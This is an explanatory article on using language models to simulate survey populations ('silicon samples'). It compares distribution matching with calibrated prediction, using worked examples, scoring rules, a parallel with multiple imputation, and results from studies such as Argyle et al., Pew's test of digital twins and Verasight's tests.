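# Distribution matching and calibrated prediction when language models simulate human populations

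## What does it mean for a language model to stand in for a population?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People state opinions in much of that text, so a model can produce a plausible answer to a survey question. If the prompt describes a kind of person, the answer tends to shift accordingly. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used this ability to run surveys without respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask a question, record the answer, and repeat with other descriptions until they have as many answers as a poll would collect. Each description is called a persona, and the set of answers is called a silicon sample. The method appeals to researchers partly because it is cheaper than a survey. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000, and a few thousand calls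 to a model cost a small fraction of that.

### One silicon sample, from start to finish

In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce how Americans voted in the 2020 presidential election. Their human data came from 5,441 respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters.

They began by tabulating eight traits of those respondents: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, and whether the person discusses politics with family and friends. Then they made up 5,441 people, drawing a value for each trait at random in proportion to how common it was. They put a short first-person description of each made-up person at the top of a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, followed by the survey question. They capped the reply at two tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one),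 enough for a candidate's name, and counted replies such as "Joe", "Biden" or "the Democratic" as votes for Biden. Over ten runs, Biden's share of the simulated vote was between 56.6% and 58.0%, compared with about 59% among the real respondents.

A pooled total like this can be right even if some personas don't answer as similar people would, probably because errors in one kind of persona offset errors in another. Sun and colleagues drew each trait separately, so their pool could include a strong Republican who was also very liberal, and no persona was based on an actual survey respondent. When they instead gave the model the real respondents' combinations of traits, Biden's share fell to 55.6%, further from the truth.

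### The founding study

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, introduced both the method and the term in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that it continued whatever text it received, without the post-training that turns later models into assistants.

Argyle and colleagues argued that a language model trained on the writing of many kinds of people picks up the biases of each group, and that the right description can elicit those of one group in particular. Critics had mostly treated bias in such models as a single, uniform defect. The paper introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. It proposed four tests of this property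 but set no numerical threshold for passing. Roughly, the text should pass for human, readers should be able to infer the described background from it, it should follow naturally from the description, and the associations among answers and demographics should resemble those found in humans.

People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so nobody should expect GPT-3, left to itself, to reproduce an election. The remedy was to take the descriptions from a survey that is representative. With $V$ for the vote and $B$ for the backstory,

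$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

The survey supplies $P(B)$, the mix of backgrounds, so the model only has to supply $P(V \mid B)$, how people with a given background vote.

For the vote study, the researchers turned each ANES respondent from 2012, 2016 and 2020 into a backstory of up to ten facts, including party and ideology, that ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the speaker voted for. They then recorded the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the candidates' names as the next word, rather than having it generate text. To compare cases, they counted any probability above 50% as a vote for that candidate.

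| Election | Republican share, ANES | Republican share, GPT-3 | Respondents whose vote GPT-3 matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have memorised the last of these results. The year with the worst total also had the best case-by-case agreement, an early sign that matching the total and predicting individual cases are different achievements. Agreement also depended heavily on how informative the backstory was, reaching 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for pure independents, which is close to chance.

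The agreement figures don't quite fit what Argyle and colleagues said they were testing. They wrote that algorithmic fidelity "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual", and in the appendix on their last study they declined to score individual matches. They declined because a model's answer is a draw, one answer picked at random with the probabilities of a distribution, and two draws from the same distribution can differ.

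The paper reports two other studies. In one, GPT-3 wrote four-word descriptions of Republicans and Democrats, and paid judges thought 61.2% of its lists were written by people, compared with 61.7% of the lists that actually were. In the other, the researchers gave GPT-3 a mock interview containing eleven of a 2016 survey respondent's answers and sampled the twelfth. The associations between pairs of answers were close to those in the human data, with an average difference of 0.026 in Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1. But the overall percentages for individual answers were often far off. Men made up 76% of the simulated respondents and 48% of the real ones, and 52% of simulated voters chose "someone else" for president, compared with 8% of real voters. Argyle and colleagues put these percentages in an appendix and based their argument on the associations.

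### Personas and digital twins

The personas described so far contain eight to ten facts, nearly all of which a pollster would ask about anyway. A persona can contain far more; a digital twin, for example, is a persona built from one real person's earlier answers or interviews.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Fourteen of the questions covered demographics, 279 covered personality and 85 covered cognitive ability. The rest dealt with economic preferences, prices and classic experiments on judgement. They put the whole record into the prompt before each new question, without retraining the model. For comparison, they built personas from the 14 demographic answers alone. Peng and colleagues report that Joon Sung Park and colleagues had earlier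 used transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people.

A twin is based on a real person, so researchers can ask both the same new question and compare the answers. They can't check Sun and colleagues' personas this way because the personas are made up.

### What the simulation is aimed at

Researchers may use a simulation to predict the distribution of answers in a whole population, such as the share of voters who back each candidate. They may instead want the conditional distribution, which is the distribution within a described group, such as women over 65. Or they may want to predict one particular person's answer.

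Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose a population divides evenly into two groups, one of which favours a policy by 90 to 10 while the other opposes it by the same margin. A model that predicts a 50/50 split in both groups matches the overall population exactly but is off by 40 percentage points in each group.

A model that predicts every group's distribution correctly may still be unable to predict what an individual will do. Gligorić takes one profile from a US dietary survey: women aged 66 to 70, weighing 60 to 70 kg, non-Hispanic White, on no special diet. Their actual energy intake varied widely, on a scale from 500 to 2,500 kilocalories. A model given only this profile could not tell the women apart, however good it was. A more detailed description fits fewer people, and a digital twin is in effect an attempt to narrow the description to one person.

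### Getting an answer out of the model

The simplest method is to ask the model for one answer per call. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) illustrates this with the question "How much do you trust vaccines?" and four options from "a lot" to "not at all". The researchers prompt the model five times, asking for a single option each time, and treat the frequencies of the replies as the model's distribution. In a silicon sample, the calls are spread across many personas, often with one call per persona.

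A setting called temperature partly determines how much the replies vary. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with the probability it assigns to that option. Near 0, it picks the most likely option almost every time, even if the split is only 51% to 49%. When Argyle and colleagues reran their mock interviews at 0.001, GPT-3 gave "white" as the race of every respondent.

Anyone with access to a model's internal probabilities can read them directly instead of sampling, as in the vote study. "Trump", "trump" and "Donald" are different tokens, so Argyle and colleagues added up the probabilities of the variants for each candidate, discarded everything else, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. This excluded "someone else", the answer that dominated the mock interview.

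Access to a model's token probabilities is also often partial. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, note that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unpopular option may get no probability. Probabilities are even harder to get for answers longer than one token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that covering 300 airport codes takes 300 to 900 runs of the model for each distribution.

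The model can also state a distribution directly. For the vaccine question, it might reply with 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. It then acts more like an expert describing the group than a respondent within it. A user who needs individual answers can still draw them from the stated figures with a random-number generator, as Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) mention in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. One reply can cover many options. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, a single call for a distribution over travel destinations yielded about 35 destinations, whereas 300 separate calls, each asking for one destination, yielded two different destinations in total.

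The formats can give different results for the same model. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared internal probabilities with stated percentages on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. For Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the most likely answer differed between the two formats on an average of 37% of the questions.

The best format also depends on whether the goal is to match subgroups or individuals. Ahnert and colleagues elicited 32 million simulated answers in eight ways from ten open-weight models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Distributions stated by the models came closest to the answers of subgroups. For matching individuals, restricting the model to a single valid option worked best on most of the surveys.

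### How far apart are two distributions?

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to be equal. If humans split 70/30 on a question and the model splits 90/10, a fifth of the model's answers have to move, so the distance is 0.2. The formula adds up the gaps and halves the sum, because every answer that leaves one option arrives at another:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.7-0.9| + |0.3-0.1|\big) = 0.2$$

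With two options, this is the gap between the shares, so GPT-3's vote totals missed by 0.013, 0.045 and 0.060 in the three elections. The 2016 vote in the mock interview had three options, and the same calculation gives 0.44.

Total variation ignores the order of the options. Suppose people's answers to the vaccine question run 40/30/20/10 from "a lot" to "not at all". One model gives 20/50/20/10, which moves a fifth of all answers from "a lot" to "somewhat". Another gives 20/30/20/30, which moves the same fifth to "not at all". Both are at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the human distribution, though the second mistake is plainly worse.

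Wasserstein distance distinguishes the two models because it measures the average number of scale steps that answers must move for the distributions to be equal. The distance is 0.2 for the first model, where a fifth of the answers must move one step, and 0.6 for the second, where a fifth must move three steps. Liu and colleagues convert this distance to an alignment score by dividing it by the length of the scale (three steps here) and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.93 for the first model and 0.80 for the second. Ahnert and colleagues use total variation for vote choice, where the parties have no natural order, and Wasserstein distance for scales of agreement.

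Either number has to be compared with a baseline. On the 2024 benchmark of Meister and colleagues, spreading answers evenly over all options gave an average total variation distance of 0.363. The best entry, in which Anthropic's Opus stated the distributions, scored 0.226. Because small samples are noisy, even a perfect simulator sampled thirty times would not score zero. Thirty answers drawn from the true human distribution were on average 0.115 away from it.

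### Two standards

According to Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, silicon sampling had several startups and hundreds of research papers behind it by October 2026. Pollsters had also adopted it, including YouGov (2026), which was promoting its own digital twins. A user can judge such a simulation by either of two standards.

Distribution matching requires simulated answers to occur with the same frequencies as the population's answers. If 70 of every 100 people who fit a description say yes, then 70 of every 100 simulated answers for that description should be yes, but it doesn't matter which personas say yes.

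In calibrated prediction, the model assigns a probability to each person's answer. Among people given a 70% probability of answering yes, 70% should say yes. The probabilities should also be as informative as the evidence about each person allows. If a simulator instead returns only its best guess for each of 100 people with a 70% probability of yes, it will answer yes every time, which is right for 70 of them but misses the 30 who say no.

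## What do the two standards require, and when do they conflict?

Suppose half the adults in a town rent their homes and half own them. A survey asks whether the town should cap rents, and 90% of renters and 30% of owners say yes, so 60% of all adults do. A researcher wants to simulate this survey with personas that mention only whether a person rents or owns.

Let $X$ be the description in the persona and $Y$ the person's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The share of yes answers among people who fit a description $x$ is

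$$p(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$$

which is 0.9 for renters and 0.3 for owners. Because the question has only two options, $p(x)$ fixes the whole conditional distribution.

### Definitions

Distribution matching has a weak version and a strong one. Let $\hat Y$ be the simulated answer. The weak version requires the right frequencies in the population as a whole:

$$P(\hat Y = y) = P(Y = y)$$

The strong version requires them within every description:

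$$P(\hat Y = y \mid X = x) = P(Y = y \mid X = x)$$

A simulator that meets the strong version also meets the weak one, provided that the personas occur in the right proportions.

Calibrated prediction applies to stated probabilities. If a simulator gives each person a probability $q(X)$ of saying yes, it is calibrated when

$$P(Y=1 \mid q(X)=r) = r$$

for every probability $r$ that it uses. The standard also requires the probabilities to be as informative as the description allows, which takes a scoring rule to make exact.

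A simulator that reports the true $p(x)$ meets both standards. It gives the right frequencies for both renters and owners. It also gives each renter a 90% probability of saying yes, and 90% of renters do. The two standards don't conflict as long as the user is content with probabilities.

The two standards still use that number for different things. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, distinguish the chance that one person gives an answer from how common the answer is in a group. The two are equal for someone picked at random from the people who fit the description, and Wu and Xiao worded their prompts that way. They tested Jev 1.14.0, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option, against archived Pew Research Center surveys. The wording did not guarantee accurate population frequencies. Jev put the share of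 respondents with medical debt at 32.0%, close to the survey's 30.0%, but it put the share with a retirement account at 69.7%, compared with 56.4% in the survey.

$Y$ can also be a combination of answers. In Wu and Xiao's example, a study of financial vulnerability needs the share of people who have both credit-card debt and a car loan. The share with each debt doesn't determine the overlap, so a simulator can match the answers to each question and still get the overlap wrong. To produce both answers, a simulator can generate one and then predict the other from it. The order wouldn't matter if the model's conditional probabilities all came from a single joint distribution, but when Wu and Xiao reversed the order in two three-question cases, Jev produced a different population each time. This check needs no human answers to the later questions, because if two orders give distributions a total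 variation distance of $D$ apart, at least one of them must be $D/2$ or more from the truth.

Both standards are relative to $X$. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two women with the same profile, one of whom eats 800 kilocalories a day and the other 2,200. A simulator's distribution for that profile can be exactly right even though the simulator can't predict which woman eats more.

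### One answer per person

Most silicon samples contain answers but no probabilities. Even a simulator with a perfect estimate of $p(x)$ has to convert a probability such as 0.9 into a yes or a no, and the two standards start to conflict at this step.

The model could give the likeliest answer for each group, which is yes for every renter and no for every owner. This is correct for 90% of renters and 70% of owners, or 80% of the town, and no other rule based on housing alone is correct more often. But only 50% of simulated residents say yes, compared with 60% of real residents, and the gap between renters and owners is 100 points instead of 60.

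It could instead draw each answer at random, so that a renter says yes with probability 0.9. The simulated share is then 60% and the gap 60 points, apart from sampling noise. A renter's drawn answer matches the real one if both are yes ($0.9 \times 0.9$) or both are no ($0.1 \times 0.1$), which happens 82% of the time. Owners' answers match 58% of the time, so accuracy across the town falls to 70%.

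| What the simulator returns | Accuracy | Share of yes | Gap between renters and owners | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's rate, as a probability | – | 60% | 60 points | 0.15 |
| The likeliest answer | 80% | 50% | 100 points | 0.20 |
| A draw | 70% | 60% | 60 points | 0.30 |

The last column averages $(q - Y)^2$, where $q$ is the simulator's output. When the outputs are stated probabilities, this average is the Brier score. A renter at 0.9 contributes 0.09 on average ($0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2$) and an owner at 0.3 contributes 0.21, so the town's average is 0.15. Some papers, including Wu and Xiao's, sum the squared errors over all the options. With two options that doubles the score, so the same forecasts would score 0.30.

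The simulator has the same perfect information about the groups in all three rows. A researcher who ranked the rows by accuracy would pick the one with the wrong share and the wrong gap.

### What happens to the spread

The variance of a yes/no answer with a yes share of 0.6 is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Some of it comes from differences between renters and owners, and the rest from disagreement among renters and among owners. To separate the two, split each person's distance from the town's average $\mu$ into the group's distance from that average and the person's distance from the group:

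$$Y - \mu = \big(p(X) - \mu\big) + \big(Y - p(X)\big)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging leaves two terms. The cross term disappears because people's distances from their own group's average sum to zero within each group. The result is the law of total variance:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{0.24} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big)}_{0.09} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{0.15}$$

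The group averages lie 0.3 above and 0.3 below 0.6, so the variance between the groups is 0.09. The variance within each group is 0.09 for renters and 0.21 for owners, an average of 0.15.

**Average answers have too little spread.** On a numerical question, such as a rating from 0 to 100, a simulator can return the average for each description. Any other guess $g$ has a larger expected squared error, because

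$$E\big[(g - Y)^2 \mid X=x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X=x) + \big(g - E[Y \mid X=x]\big)^2$$

and only the last term depends on the guess. But a set of averages contains no disagreement within groups. In the town it would keep 0.09 of the 0.24, a dispersion ratio of 0.375 in variance or 0.61 in standard deviation. The ratio in variance always equals the share of variation that the description explains, and for many opinions that share is tiny. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, report that political leaning explains only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks. A perfect predictor that knew nothing but political leaning, and returned averages, would produce answers with about 12% of the real standard deviation.

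An average can also be an answer that nobody gives. For the two women above, the average is 1,500 kilocalories, which is wrong by 700 for each. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) describes the same problem in training text encoders. When several unlike words could fill a gap, the prediction with the lowest squared error lies somewhere among them and may not match any of them.

**Simulating each person's most likely answer exaggerates the differences between groups.** The overall spread can still look about right. In the town, the simulated answers split 50/50, which gives a variance of 0.25 and a dispersion ratio of 1.04. But all of that variance lies between renters and owners, so housing explains 100% of the variation in the simulated answers, compared with 37.5% in the real ones.

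The exaggeration comes from rounding 0.9 up to 1 and 0.3 down to 0. If 60% of owners favoured the cap, rounding would take both groups to 1 and erase a real 30-point gap. Choosing the most likely answer therefore widens differences between groups on opposite sides of 50% and erases differences between groups on the same side. So a sample full of stereotypes is weak evidence of what the model has learned about each group. Chen and colleagues found that Claude and Llama models overstated how much people's demographics explain, but wrong group rates, rounding, or both could have caused this.

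**Draws double the squared error.** A draw keeps both parts of the variance. Given the description, the draw and the real answer are independent and have the same average, so their variances add:

$$E\big[(\hat Y - Y)^2 \mid X\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat Y \mid X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)$$

In the town this is $2 \times 0.15 = 0.30$. The real person and the simulated person both depart from the group's average, in unrelated directions.

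Engineers who restore damaged images face the same choice, since the restoration with the lowest average error doesn't generally have the statistics of real images. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) proves that matching those statistics never requires more than twice the lowest achievable mean squared error, and that drawing from the conditional distribution of original images given the damaged one stays within this limit. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) extends the argument to compressed data.

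### Between the best guess and the full draw

A simulator can also draw with less than the real spread. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on generative models, shows that if the draws have the right average and a variance of $V$ around it, the squared error is $P + V$, where $P$ is the squared error of the average itself. The error rises from $P$ to $2P$ as the variance rises from zero to its real value. A developer who tunes a simulator to minimise squared error against individual people can therefore keep reducing the error by removing variety until none is left.

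With yes/no answers, reducing the spread also moves the average. At a temperature of 0.5, a model squares its probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the renters' 0.9 becomes 0.988 and the owners' 0.3 becomes 0.155. Accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, but the yes share falls to 57% and the gap between the two groups grows to 83 points.

Matching only the overall share sacrifices less accuracy than matching every group. Suppose the simulator answers yes for all renters and for one owner in five, picked at random. The total is the correct 60%. Accuracy is 90% for renters and 62% for owners, or 76% for the town, six points better than ordinary draws. However, the gap between renters and owners is 80 points instead of 60. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for images: drawing from the conditional distribution often adds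 more error than is needed to match the overall distribution. It is the best method only in special cases, such as when the input determines some features of the image perfectly and contains no information about the rest. In the town, matching only the total lowers accuracy by four points and matching every group lowers it by ten, so a pollster who will publish only the total has no reason to match every group.

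### Neither standard secures the other

A simulator that gives everybody in the town a 60% chance of saying yes is calibrated, because 60% of them do say yes. But it gives renters and owners the same forecast, even though their rates differ. Its Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.15 for forecasting each group's own rate, and the difference of 0.09 is exactly the variance between groups. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call this the climatological forecaster, after a weather forecaster who issues the long-run record as the forecast every day.

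Distribution matching can also be satisfied without predicting individuals well. Suppose we collect the real answers of everyone in the town, shuffle them, and hand them back at random. The overall frequencies match perfectly, with a total variation distance of zero, but the answer each person receives is unrelated to their real one. The two agree 52% of the time, and the squared error is 0.48. If we shuffle separately among renters and among owners, even the strong version of distribution matching holds exactly, but accuracy rises only to about 70%, the same as for a draw.

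The overall share can be right while every individual probability points the wrong way. A simulator that gives renters 30% and owners 90% still averages 60%. Its Brier score is 0.51, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone. Gneiting and colleagues also include a forecaster of this kind, which they call sign-biased.

Checking calibration separately for renters and owners would reveal the errors in both of these simulators. If $q$ depends only on the description and is calibrated within each description, then $q(x)$ must equal $p(x)$, and draws from it satisfy the strong version of distribution matching. So the two standards require the same probabilities when both are applied to every description. But nobody can run this check on a persona with ten facts, because a survey may contain only one person who fits it.

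### Scoring a stated probability

Gneiting and colleagues propose that a forecaster should maximise "sharpness subject to calibration". Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, so it can be measured without outcomes, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. In the town, 60% for everyone and 90/30 are both calibrated, but 90/30 is better because it is sharper. A 100/0 forecast would be sharper still, but it is not calibrated, because 30% of the people given a 0% chance of saying yes do say yes.

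A simulation of 10,000 rounds showed the need for both ideas. In each round a computer picked a number $\mu$ at random and then an outcome scattered around $\mu$. The ideal forecaster knew $\mu$ and gave the correct distribution around it. The climatological forecaster didn't know $\mu$ and gave the same wide distribution every time. Both passed the usual test of calibration, because their 90% intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% and 90.7% of rounds. The intervals were 3.29 wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.65 for the climatological one. Two more forecasters, with deliberate errors built in, also came within half a point of 90%.

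A proper scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in a single penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement costs more. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

and only $q = p$ makes the second term zero.

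Absolute error, $|q - Y|$, looks similar but isn't proper. For a renter, reporting the true probability of 90% gives an average error of 0.18, but reporting 100% lowers it to 0.10. A forecaster scored this way does best by rounding every probability to 0 or 1, which means always returning the most likely answer. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer that occurred, is also proper. However, the average penalty becomes infinite if the forecaster gives a probability of zero to even one answer that occurs.

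The Brier score splits into a calibration error and the variation that remains among people who received the same probability:

| Probability for renters / owners | Calibration error | Remaining variation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 30% / 90% | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The split shows which simulators are worth repairing. The simulator that reverses the groups gets the worst score, but a researcher with some real answers could relabel its 30% as 90% and its 90% as 30% to get the ideal forecast. Relabelling can't help the simulator that predicts 60% for everyone, because its output doesn't distinguish between people.

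### The same problem in missing data

Survey statisticians faced this choice long before language models existed. When a respondent skips a question, an analyst may fill the gap with a value inferred from the person's other answers, which is called imputation. The obvious method is to fill in the best guess.

Donald Rubin argued against it in the 1970s. According to *Historic overview*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, a colleague working with US income data asked Rubin how to handle variances that existing methods couldn't compute properly. In a 1977 report, Rubin proposed drawing each missing value from a distribution several times, to give analysts several completed versions of the data. About five versions would be enough. Statisticians call this method multiple imputation.

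The case for distribution matching depends on who will use the data. In *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, Rubin (1996) explains that he designed multiple imputation for public databases, where one organisation fills in the missing data and other people do the analysis. Those users want valid conclusions about the population, such as averages and correlations, and don't need to recover what any one respondent would have said. An analyst who receives a silicon sample often wants the same.

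van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, measured the harm that best guesses do. He generated samples of 1,000 people, deleted half the values of one variable at random, and filled the gaps either with the regression prediction ("predict") or with that prediction plus random noise of the right size ("draw"). These are his results when the predictors were weak:

| Quantity | Complete data | Predict | Draw |
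|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share above the true 90th percentile | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the main predictor | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Share of variance explained | 26% | 41% | 26% |
| Mean squared error of the filled values | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Draws reproduced every feature of the complete data but had exactly twice the squared error of best guesses. When predictors were strong, best guesses distorted the data much less, raising the correlation only from 0.87 to 0.90. Demographic facts are usually weak predictors of opinion, so silicon samples resemble the weak-predictor case, where the distortion was larger. They are also more vulnerable to this distortion because they may contain no real answers, whereas half of van Buuren's values were real.

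He makes the same argument in a section of his textbook called *Imputation is not prediction*. In its simulation, the root mean squared error was 0.725 for best guesses and 1.025 for draws. The ratio is about the square root of two, so the squared error doubled here as well. He concludes that the method with the lowest error is a bad method of imputation.

Nair, Kidambi and colleagues (2013), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Missing Value Imputation Algorithms*, took up Rubin's objection to scoring imputed values against the true ones. They compared conditional distributions instead. To test their scores, they entered the true distribution as a competitor, because a sound score should rank it first. Accuracy fails that test in the town, where draws from the true distribution are 70% accurate and the most likely answers are 80% accurate.

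Averaging several draws per person also recovers much of the accuracy lost by using a single draw. In the town, the average of $m$ independent draws has an expected squared error of $0.15 \times (1 + 1/m)$, which is 0.30 for one draw and 0.18 for five. An analyst can compute the population's figures from each completed set and average each person's draws across sets to get a probability for that person.

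*Inference with Imputed Data* (2022), a critique of Rubin's method, argues that random imputation is well grounded only if the modelled distribution is close to the true distribution of the missing data, so the precedent supports draws only under that condition. Draws from a wrong distribution are still wrong, even though they vary realistically. Imputers can at least fit their model to the people who answered the question. Researchers who use a silicon sample because nobody has yet asked the question have no such answers and must trust the language model's distribution.

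Even draws from a correct distribution can mislead an analyst who studies a trait that the description left out. Robert Fay showed in 1992 that multiple imputation could systematically understate how strongly variables were related. Xiao-Li Meng traced the problem to imputation models that omitted relationships the later analysis needed. Suppose young renters in the town favour the cap more than old renters do. If the persona mentions only housing, the simulator gives both groups a 0.9 probability of favouring the cap, and an analyst who later attaches ages to the personas will find no difference between young and old renters. To prevent this, the researcher has to know which traits the analysis will use and include them all in the personas before generating the sample.

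## How well do simulated samples reproduce the spread of human answers?

In September 2026, Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins against its own surveys. Pew built each twin from the demographic profile and earlier answers of a member of its standing panel of US adults (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*). *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

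A simulated sample can misstate the overall percentages, the amount of disagreement among people who fit the same description, or the differences between groups. Near-unanimous answers distort the percentages and remove most of the disagreement. If 70% of people give an answer and 98% of their simulated twins do, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.02. A simulation can also overstate or understate the gap between groups such as Republicans and Democrats.

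### Overall percentages

The July 2026 study by Chen and colleagues shows how much the overall fit depends on the output format. They tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults, and sixteen from the World Values Survey (WVS), which covered 63 countries. For each question, they gave the model the demographic profile of each of about 100 real respondents, including political views and party for the GSS and country for the WVS. They used two prompts, one asking for a single answer and the other for a probability for every option.

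The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and human distributions, averaged over questions. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

| Model | GSS, single answers | GSS, stated probabilities | WVS, single answers | WVS, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
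| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

Stated probabilities came closer every time, although the smaller models often failed to produce usable ones. On the WVS, 85% of Llama 8B's replies and 40% of Haiku's were invalid. Chen and colleagues describe the GSS figures for stated probabilities as essentially the human distribution. This overstates the fit, because on a question that divides people 50/50, a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to a simulated split of about 62/38. A divergence of 0.08 corresponds to about 81/19. Despite the good overall fit, no model predicted a person's answer better than a table of the most common answer in each demographic group.

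Wang and colleagues found much larger errors with internal probabilities. They tested eleven open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including Gemma 4, OLMo 3 and Qwen3.5, on two surveys. They used 1,000 respondents and 63 questions from a 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality, and 1,513 US respondents and 27 questions from the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) module on national identity. Each model was given eight of a person's other answers and returned a probability for every option. Averaged over all respondents, these probabilities differed from the human distribution by 22 to 51 percentage points in total variation distance. Adding fifteen demographic facts to the prompt improved the median model by less than one point.

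For comparison, Wang and colleagues fitted a regression to other respondents' answers to the same question, using the same information about each person. Its predictions were off by about two points. Nobody can fit such a regression for a new question, but the comparison shows the models' errors didn't come from a lack of information in the prompt.

Simulated samples match some headline percentages closely. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a test of a system called THESEUS, which came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 on which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress. On newer or lower-profile questions, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in such results. Its earlier *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes the same pattern, with an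 error of around four points on often-asked, highly polarised questions and much worse results on others.

Presidential approval is easy to simulate, plausibly for two reasons. Pollsters publish the answer constantly, so it appears often in the text that models learn from. Party also largely determines the answer, so a persona that mentions party is a strong predictor, and van Buuren's regressions showed that best guesses distort a distribution little when predictors are strong. Neither advantage extends to questions that nobody has asked before, which are the ones a client would have most reason to pay to simulate.

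A total close to the human figure can also hide large subgroup errors that cancel out. THESEUS was off by 6.6 points overall, but by 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. According to Verasight, the model pulled every group towards a 50/50 split. On a question that divides the parties, this moves Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so much of the error cancels in the total. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes a similar case from 2025, in which totals within four points hid errors that averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest ones. Some of the subgroup error is noise in the human figures, since a group of 50 respondents has a margin of error of about 14 points. Simulating more respondents barely reduced THESEUS's overall error, which went from 6.8 to 6.7 points when their number rose from 500 to 5,000, because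 extra draws don't correct a wrong distribution.

Vendors report better results. CMOtech UK covered a study of Electric Twin, a commercial simulator, in which simulated respondents' answers fell within the same range as real people's on most questions. Electric Twin stands to gain from this finding. Falling within a range is also a looser test than requiring a small average error, because samples from different human panels differ from one another.

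Simulated percentages can change for reasons unrelated to public opinion. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that minor changes in wording altered the distribution of ChatGPT's answers. A prompt from April 2023 also gave significantly different results that July, after the underlying model had changed. Newer models are still sensitive to how a question is presented. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options on the GSS, about 10% of the single answers from both Claude models changed.

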